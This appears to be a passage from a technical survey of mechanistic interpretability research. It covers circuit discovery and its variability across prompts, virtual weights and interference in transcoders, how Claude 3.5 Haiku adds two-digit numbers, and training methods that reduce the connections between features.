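The easiest way to cover many inputs is to choose a task, measure how much each connection matters on many prompts, and average the results. Researchers keep the connections that matter most and call them the circuit for the task. Most of these studies treat whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, so their graphs are coarser than attribution graphs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) explain in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that earlier studies often examined single prompts, which gave little insight into how a model handles a task as a whole.

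One method, automated circuit discovery (ACDC), removes connections one at a time:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the information the task requires.
2. Choose an edge and replace what it carries with what it would carry on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's output probabilities barely change, delete the edge.
4. Repeat for the other edges, leaving the deleted ones in their corrupted state.

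Extracting circuits takes a lot of computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract them from five models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it applies the attribution patching formula to edges. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients. Researchers then average each edge's score over the prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

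An average can hide what happens on individual prompts. If an edge contributes 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, its average is zero, even though it matters on all of them. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that some edges do change sign between prompts of the same task. One team in this competition repeatedly resampled the data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. Combined with two other changes to edge selection, this worked well on most tasks. Arad and colleagues scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, where 0 is best. On the task of naming the person who receives something, the team scored between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random edges. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.45, much worse than two versions of EAP-IG, which scored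 0.13 and 0.14.

### How much the circuits shift

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a task's circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, with a margin of error. They calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on the naming task. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

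They then extracted circuits repeatedly from GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 edges.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled | 0.56 | 44% |
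| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, so the averages cover different tasks, which may partly explain the result.

The researchers' own choices could matter even more. Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined the scores and what they substituted for the removed activity on the task of completing a year with a later one. The new circuit had 10 edges instead of 28, and only 3 edges were in both. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure gave no clear reason to prefer either.

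Better scoring can reduce some of this instability. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, even if most of the change happens while the gradient is high. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 during the first half of the path from the corrupted prompt to the original, while the gradient is 1, then stays at 4 while the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives it a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, although it changed the output by 4. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change in each step by the gradient in that step and add the results, which gives 4. When they resampled the prompts, their circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable.

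Better scoring did not remove the differences between wordings. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. In one case, when they took a circuit that should promote plural verbs from one sentence and applied it to another, the model favoured singular verbs. They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the task can be worded in practically unlimited ways.

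### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two circuits with different edges may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, the average overlap was only 0.39 between circuits for words of similar frequency and 0.37 between circuits for words of different frequencies.

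The variation between the copying circuits seems to come mostly from the extraction method, which has to choose among connections that can replace one another, rather than from the model handling rare and common words differently. Edges found for only one frequency range helped with the others almost as much as with their own, giving between 81% and 97% of the benefit. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test did detect real differences in small models that the researchers had trained to use separate components for two rules.

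Common ways of scoring circuits can hide such variation. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

These results don't necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues, who changed the sentence structure as well as the words. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found less agreement between circuits when it varied reasonable choices in the analysis, such as the type of ablation, in a model with 144 attention heads. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but agreement between their functions measured only 0.01, where chance would give 0. Overlap alone is therefore weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism. Trying each circuit on the other's prompts is a better test.

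### Merging graphs from several prompts

A task may not have a single circuit, so researchers can start from individual prompts and group them by similarity. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt, sorts the circuits into families and summarises each family with a representative circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups prompts without using task labels. In all three models tested, every group contained prompts from only one task, and many contained only one variant of it, such as naming tasks with three people instead of two.

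A similar approach can work with features. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) sorted about 18,000 prompts into 500 groups by the model's activity, found a feature circuit for each prompt in a group, and clustered the connected features into modules.

Some evidence suggests that circuits for individual prompts share parts. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), circuits for 200 facts in GPT-2 Large overlapped far more than random sets of components of the same size. This is a weak comparison, though, because some components probably matter for almost any text.

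Attribution graphs are harder to merge because the same feature can appear at different token positions in different prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) deals with this by tracking features and ignoring where they occur. It takes several phrasings of one fact, adds up each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt, and divides by that prompt's median. It then drops features that change in opposite directions on different phrasings, and combines the remaining scores s₁ to s_m with a power mean:

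((s₁^ρ + … + s_m^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ).

Setting ρ to ½ favours features that recur across phrasings, while setting it to 2 favours features with a strong effect on any one of them. Suppose one feature scores 1 on all four phrasings of a fact, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, the first feature's combined score is 1 and the second's is 0.25. With ρ = 2, the scores are 1 and 2, so the second feature ranks higher.

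Another option is to keep whatever appears in enough of the graphs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds a task's circuit from the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits for individual prompts. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the same idea to pruning settings, pruning each attribution graph with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds and keeping only the edges that survive all nine. On 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the nine versions of a graph had an average overlap of 0.33, partly because Parekh chose the thresholds to give different results. About 40 times as many edges appeared in at least one version as in all nine, but the edges common to all nine carried 81% of the total edge weight in the full graph. This method shows which edges depend on the choice of threshold, but not whether an edge recurs on other prompts.

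Feature splitting limits what this kind of voting can find. In the experiment with "during", a merged graph that kept only features active on all twelve prompts would have no feature for producing "during", even though the model produced it every time. A lower threshold might not help. If four narrow features were each active on three of the twelve prompts, a majority vote would remove them all. Grouping the four into one supernode before merging would keep them, but a person or a program would first have to recognise that they play the same role.

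## Feature connections that hold for every prompt

With transcoders, part of the connection between two features is the same on every prompt. This gives a more direct way to learn how the features interact in general than merging graphs from several prompts, which is slow.

### Virtual weights

This fixed part is called a virtual weight. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

Vₛₜ = (Σ_ℓ dₛ,ℓ) · eₜ,

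where dₛ,ℓ is the decoder vector through which the source writes to layer ℓ, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. These vectors don't change after training, so a researcher can calculate a virtual weight without running the model on any text.

On a given prompt, the edge between two features at the same token position is the source's activation times the virtual weight, plus any contribution through attention heads. In an earlier example, a connection of strength 0.5 consisted of 0.3 through the residual stream, which is the virtual weight, and 0.2 through an attention head, which would change with the attention pattern.

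Features at different positions connect only through attention heads, so virtual weights leave out those connections. Ameisen and colleagues point out that researchers could also calculate a fixed weight for each head. But they would still have to know where each head attends, and information can pass through several heads in a row.

### Interference

Many virtual weights have nothing to do with how the model works. They are a side effect of superposition, in which features' directions overlap.

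Suppose a network handles three unrelated topics: French, chess and the programming language Java. For each topic, an early feature writes along some direction of length 1, and a later feature reads along the same direction. With three dimensions, each topic could have its own axis, and unrelated features would have virtual weights of zero. With only two dimensions, at least one pair of directions must have a dot product of 0.5 or more, or −0.5 or less. If the directions are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the virtual weights are:

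| Early feature | Later French feature | Later chess feature | Later Java feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chess | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Java | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the weights of 1 are useful. When the early French feature has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the pre-activation of the later chess feature. If the chess feature has a threshold of 3, it stays off and the connection does no harm. But the table still shows a connection from French to chess that is half as strong as the useful ones. Researchers call such connections interference weights.

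In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games.

Ameisen and colleagues then took 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens of text to see which connected pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They treat this result as only suggestive, because the sample may have missed the texts where those connections matter.

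### Correcting for co-activation

If two features are never active together, a positive weight between them probably has no effect. One correction therefore multiplies the virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together. Dunefsky and colleagues used a version of this called expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA = E[aₛ × 1(aₜ > 0)] × Vₛₜ.

E is the average over many tokens, aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, and 1(aₜ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The result is close to the average edge between the two features over many attribution graphs, excluding the part that passes through attention.

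Weak activations are often unrelated to a feature's main meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues give more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = (E[aₛ × aₜ] / E[aₜ]) × Vₛₜ.

For example, suppose a chess feature has an activation of 4 on 10 out of 100 tokens. It has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a feature for chess pieces and 2.0 to a feature for recipes:

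| | Chess pieces | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Tokens where the target is active | 5 | 20 |
| Tokens where both are active | 5 | 1 |
| Target's activation | 3 | 0.5 on the shared token, 2 on the others |
| ERA | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.04 × 2.0 = 0.08 |
| TWERA | (0.60 / 0.15) × 0.5 = 2.0 | (0.02 / 0.385) × 2.0 ≈ 0.10 |

Recipes score far higher than chess pieces by virtual weight alone. Chess pieces score slightly higher by ERA and about 20 times as high by TWERA. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many unrelated features dropped out, but features for ultimate frisbee and for the names of games remained near the top.

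TWERA has two important weaknesses. First, it depends heavily on co-activation. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. If a source has an activation of 50 whenever the chess-piece feature is active, a virtual weight of 0.01 is enough for a score of 0.5, five times that of the recipe connection. The source may have little influence on the chess-piece feature and only be active in the same texts.

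The second weakness is that the correction can miss inhibition. In the toy network from earlier, feature A has a connection of strength −0.6 to feature D. If A always keeps D off when both could be active, the two never appear together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero. The correction then discards the connection as unused, even though it is the reason D stays off.

### Interference in a one-layer model

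Co-activation also can't show whether a connection improves the model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) measured this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and no normalisation. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP layer and rewrote the whole model as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits, including the weights that determine which positions attention heads attend to and what they copy.

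The rewritten model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count, because every pair of nodes has its own weight. With an error term for the transcoder, it produces exactly the same outputs as the original.

Turner and colleagues gave the weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. If a weight w connects a source with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, its effectiveness is

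½ × w² × E[s² × p × (1 − p)].

Suppose w is 2 and s is always 1. The effectiveness is 0.5 if the token's probability is always 0.5, but about 0.002 if the probability is always 0.001. A large weight to an implausible token therefore has low effectiveness.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when researchers remove a weight. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so a weight with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse. Helpfulness takes little computation for weights that lead directly to the logits but a lot for the others. Turner and colleagues therefore used samples to estimate overall helpfulness, though they calculated effectiveness for every weight.

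One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to write "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights, and its helpfulness is negative. The weight to "E" has the second-highest effectiveness, after the weight to "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. This example involves no learned features, so a bad transcoder can't explain the interference.

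A feature's largest weights can be helpful or misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they helpfully promote Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, they promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

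Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in lists of code declarations. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but attention heads supply position inputs that almost exactly offset them. The total is roughly constant, so these large weights don't show that the feature tracks position. The most effective weights include strong negative ones from spaces and other blank characters. Attention to nearby code pushes the feature toward activating on both line breaks and blank characters, and the negative weights stop it from activating on the blank characters. ERA would miss much of this because it excludes tokens where the target feature is inactive. Turner and colleagues instead recalculate the feature's activation without the weight.

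In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The normal loss was 3.38. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights. When they kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

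Better scores probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Keeping all such weights is a strict standard, since many help only a little. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, ignoring any effects of removing many weights at once. That is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model, almost three times as many as the model's original parameters.

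They conclude that researchers need to both remove interference and find better nodes. For example, if the model treats tokens according to their language or part of speech, connections between those groups might be much simpler than connections between single tokens. They also say that their scores don't scale well to large models, where approximations like ERA and TWERA may still be useful.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

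Another way to avoid interference is to consider only features active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, starting with a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=".

The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the size of the answer:

- **Last digit:** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination. This activates features for a sum ending in 5.
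- **Rough size:** Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate features for pairs of roughly those sizes. These activate features for a sum near 92. Another path estimates the size somewhat more precisely.

The paths then combine. A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 is most likely 95, and late features for sums ending in 95 promote that answer.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features. Each works like an entry in an addition table, connecting a property of the two inputs to a property of their sum.

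The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activations. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 with confidence. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size path but didn't affect the last-digit path.

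The 98 may be partly luck. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments are good evidence for two separate paths, but they don't show that the exact wrong answer is predictable.

### All two-digit sums

One graph can't show whether Haiku adds other numbers in the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to one of the numbers produces a stripe, a feature for a particular sum produces a diagonal line, and a feature for last digits produces a regular pattern of points. Each plot completely describes when the feature is active on this task.

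They then looked at the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the sums. For the 18-layer model, an interactive map of these connections covers 2,931 features. Most of the connections made sense. Features for single numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

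The lookup-table features are there for a mathematical reason. Before a feature's threshold applies, its input from the two numbers is a sum of separate contributions, g(a) + h(b). This means that

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" has a threshold of 1, and 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 each give it a pre-activation of 1.2, for a total of 2.4. The pre-activations for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must also total 2.4, because these sums combine the same four inputs and each input contributes a fixed amount. At least one of them must then reach 1.2 and activate the feature, although their sums are 4 and 6. So no feature can recognise a sum in general in a single step from separate features for the two numbers.

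A network can compute the last digit of a sum in two steps. A lookup-table feature can receive an input of 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another input of 1 if the second ends in 9. With a threshold of 1.5, it activates only when both are true. A later feature can then add up the outputs of the lookup-table features for every pair of digits whose sum ends in 5.

The analysis of addition is probably the clearest success for virtual weights so far. But addition is unusually easy to study, and restricting the analysis to a narrow task leaves out whatever the same features do in other tasks. Ameisen and colleagues say they mostly found global connections rather difficult to understand.

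### Lookup tables or a helix?

Other evidence suggests that language models add numbers geometrically. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same 10,000 sums in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the models' activity for a number a follows a generalised helix, built from nine quantities:

a, and both cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

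The first quantity places numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers. The circle for T = 10 therefore represents the last digit, while the line and the circle for T = 100 represent the size.

To add two numbers, a model can add their angles. On the T = 100 circle, each increase of 1 is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

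Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity at that number's position with the helix fitted for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right answer at the layer where it worked best. It compares the helix with the model's real activity for the right number and with the nine directions along which that activity varies most.

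| Task | Real activity | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

The helix captured most of what the model used for addition and subtraction, but it did worse than the nine main directions on multiplication and division. The model's representation of numbers probably has other structure that matters for those tasks.

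Periodic patterns alone would have been weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in the number representations of all kinds of language models, but only some combinations of training data, architecture, tokenisation and optimiser produced a geometry in which a linear method could separate the numbers.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) strengthens the geometric account. It found 28 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help the model add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups that each compute the sum for one period, such as 10. For "six months after August", the model uses the same base-10 mechanism as for ordinary sums, then converts the result back into a month. Copying activity between ordinary sums and questions about months changes the answers predictably, which is consistent with a shared mechanism.

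Lindsey and colleagues use addition as their example of transcoders breaking up geometry because the lookup-table features don't reveal a helix. Ten separate features for the last digit can contain all the information in a circle, but they don't show that 6 lies next to 7, or that 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 follow the same rule. A researcher who saw only these features might conclude that the model had memorised an addition table.

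Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts complement each other. Their paths for the last digit and the rough size resemble high- and low-precision versions of the calculation with angles, and some of their features respond to much the same sums as neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They concede that some of their less important features may be artifacts of the periodic structure. But repeating patterns can't describe some important features, such as those for sums that start with 9, so the helix account also seems incomplete.

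The comparison is also indirect because the two groups studied different models. A better test would apply both methods to one model and check where the two explanations predict different results. If the model used a table, damaging the entry for 6 + 9 should spoil only sums with those last digits, whereas damaging a shared circle should affect many other sums. Telling them apart therefore requires interventions on more sums than 36 + 59.

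It may be possible to recover the geometry from the features afterwards. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) describes three ways in which sparse autoencoders can represent a curved shape. The first uses a separate feature for every point, which is shattering in the strict sense. The second uses a few shared features that work like coordinates. The third is in between, and is what Goodfire observed in real networks. Each feature covers a region of the shape, and the regions partly overlap. For example, one feature covered the cold end of a temperature curve and another the hot end.

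Goodfire then grouped features by the statistical relationships between their activations and examined the space each group spans. This revealed several curved shapes in Llama-3.1-8B that no one had specified in advance. The method used autoencoders, which describe only what a model represents. Applying it to transcoders might reveal a circle behind the lookup-table features, but researchers would still need to show that the connections between those features amount to adding angles.

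## Training for fewer connections between features

Methods like TWERA try to filter out interference after training, but researchers have also tried to train for fewer connections. Training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder normally limits how many features are active at once, but not how many of them interact. If 50 features are active before a layer and 50 after it, the layer can still connect all 2,500 pairs.

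In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compare understanding how features connect to reading computer code. A function with 5 inputs may be easy to follow, but one with 32,000 would be nearly impossible to reason about, even if every input had a clear name. Researchers can look for features that interact less within an existing model, or train the model itself to have fewer connections.

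### Rotating the activations

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to reduce connections by describing a model's activity along different directions. Sparse autoencoders learn more features than a layer has dimensions, but this method assumes that there are no more features than dimensions. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, with two steps for each layer:

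1. Find the main directions along which the layer's activity varies, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest so that they vary equally.
2. Measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer's features on many inputs. Rotate the axes to line up with the main patterns of influence, and drop directions that have almost none.

Suppose the next layer computes y₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each output depends on both x₁ and x₂, so there are four connections. The method would replace x₁ and x₂ with one direction for their sum and another for their difference. Then y₁ depends only on the sum and y₂ only on the difference, which leaves two connections. In a real network, the gradients of one layer's outputs with respect to the previous layer's activations change with the network's input, so a single rotation has to suit all inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved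 that their rotation always gives the fewest connections.

The researchers compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation but ignores their influence on the next layer. In small image classifiers, their method always needed fewer connections to keep nearly the same accuracy. It also isolated a direction that separates animals from vehicles. When the researchers used the true labels to correct the value along this direction, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests they had interpreted the direction correctly.

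The results on language models were much weaker. In GPT-2 Small, both methods could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in a layer before the loss rose by 0.1, and the difference between them was small and noisy. Removing 95% of the connections between two sets of 768 directions would still leave about 29,000. Apart from a few features that track position in the text, the features were not particularly interpretable. The second step alone took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU.

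Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form does not work for large language models. They suspect that the assumption about the number of features was wrong, as one would expect if language models use superposition.

### Penalising the Jacobian

Jacobian sparse autoencoders keep the large dictionaries but change the training objective. Farnik and colleagues train two autoencoders together, one on an MLP layer's input x and one on its output y. Each keeps only its k strongest features on each token. The Jacobian J records how fast each output feature changes as each input feature changes. Training minimises

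MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions. The third adds up the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, and λ sets its weight.

For example, suppose two input features and two output features are active, and there are two possible pairs of dictionaries, A and B. Their Jacobians are:

| | A: input 1 | A: input 2 | B: input 1 | B: input 2 |
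|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The absolute values add up to 2.8 for A and 2 for B. With λ = 1 and k = 2, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours B if both pairs reconstruct the activity equally well. The squares of the entries add up to 2 in both cases, so penalising the squares instead would favour neither.

With the same numbers, training would still select B if its reconstruction error were 0.1 higher, which is a risk because A might describe the model's computation better.

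With 32,000 features in each dictionary, a full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. But only entries that connect active features can differ from zero, so with k = 32 active features in each dictionary, at most 1,024 entries are nonzero. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian autoencoders took 72 minutes, while training one ordinary autoencoder took 33, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two autoencoders.

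In tests on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, a suitable λ left far fewer large Jacobian entries. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary autoencoders. Larger values of λ damaged reconstruction, mostly of the layer's output.

A Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes, so it could miss a connection that matters when a feature changes a lot. To check this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input features, whose median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the size of the change in the output feature was almost exactly what the Jacobian predicted. The penalty also reduced connections much more in the trained model than in a model with random weights, which suggests that the method detects structure that the model learned.

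Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, found a smaller benefit. They ranked the connections between two autoencoders by importance and measured how the model's predictions changed as they kept fewer of the top ones. In a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian autoencoders scored 8.5% better overall than ordinary ones. The Jacobian autoencoders did better in the two middle layers but worse in the first and last.

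Fillingham and colleagues also proposed staircase autoencoders, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features of earlier layers plus some new ones. A feature that persists through the model then doesn't need a new version at every layer. Across whole transformer blocks, these autoencoders scored 63% better than ordinary ones when the researchers divided the score by the number of possible connections, but 29% worse when they did not. Dividing favours staircase autoencoders because their larger dictionaries have more possible connections. The undivided score seems more relevant to someone reading the connections.

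These methods weaken connections but don't usually remove them completely. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (Drori, 2025) instead learns a mask that switches each virtual weight on or off for all inputs. Training rewards accurate reconstruction both with and without the mask, agreement between the two versions, and few connections.

Drori tested this on Pythia-70M and examined a version with about 100 connections per feature. Many features and connections made sense, but a large share of the features had died, and Drori doubted that the results gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders. Feature splitting also adds connections, because a feature that could depend on one "animal" feature may need separate connections to features for elephants, lizards and cats. The method also uses a lot of memory because the mask has an entry for every pair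 of features, so doubling the size of the dictionaries quadruples the size of the mask.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the dictionary. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

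Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so the neurons and dimensions themselves can serve as nodes. This avoids the reconstruction errors of a transcoder. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds that it guarantees there are no interference weights.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

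One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron activates on both kinds of opening mark. A "quote type" neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark. It copies the quote type to the last position, where this promotes the matching mark.

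Only 41 edges connect the circuit's four main components to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without starting from the task.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. For example, two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in 20 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.1, which is below that threshold.

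Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. However, the simple description of this circuit leaves out 59 nodes with 1,217 edges.

The main drawback is that, at a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the model's predictions worse, even as it makes the circuits smaller. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

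They don't expect to train frontier models this way. They would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which might show what kinds of circuits to look for in more capable models.

### Small circuits can be misleading

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that the sparse ones have smaller circuits. But the pruning algorithm could also find circuits for things the original model doesn't do. In one task, the model had to follow a person's name with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" for men and "when" for women. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

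Pruned circuits could also behave differently from the model on new prompts. Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman. On these sentences, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability.

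Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not the sparse training. The algorithm searches for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, whether or not the model normally uses them that way. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, and suspects that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might give more faithful but larger circuits. Attribution graphs may be less vulnerable because their pruning doesn't directly optimise the model's answers, but Drori thinks someone should test this.

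Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine one weight at a time instead of pruning circuits. They remove a weight, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule on new text. A rule passes only if keeping the weight just where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, keeping it just where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of all tokens.

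| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

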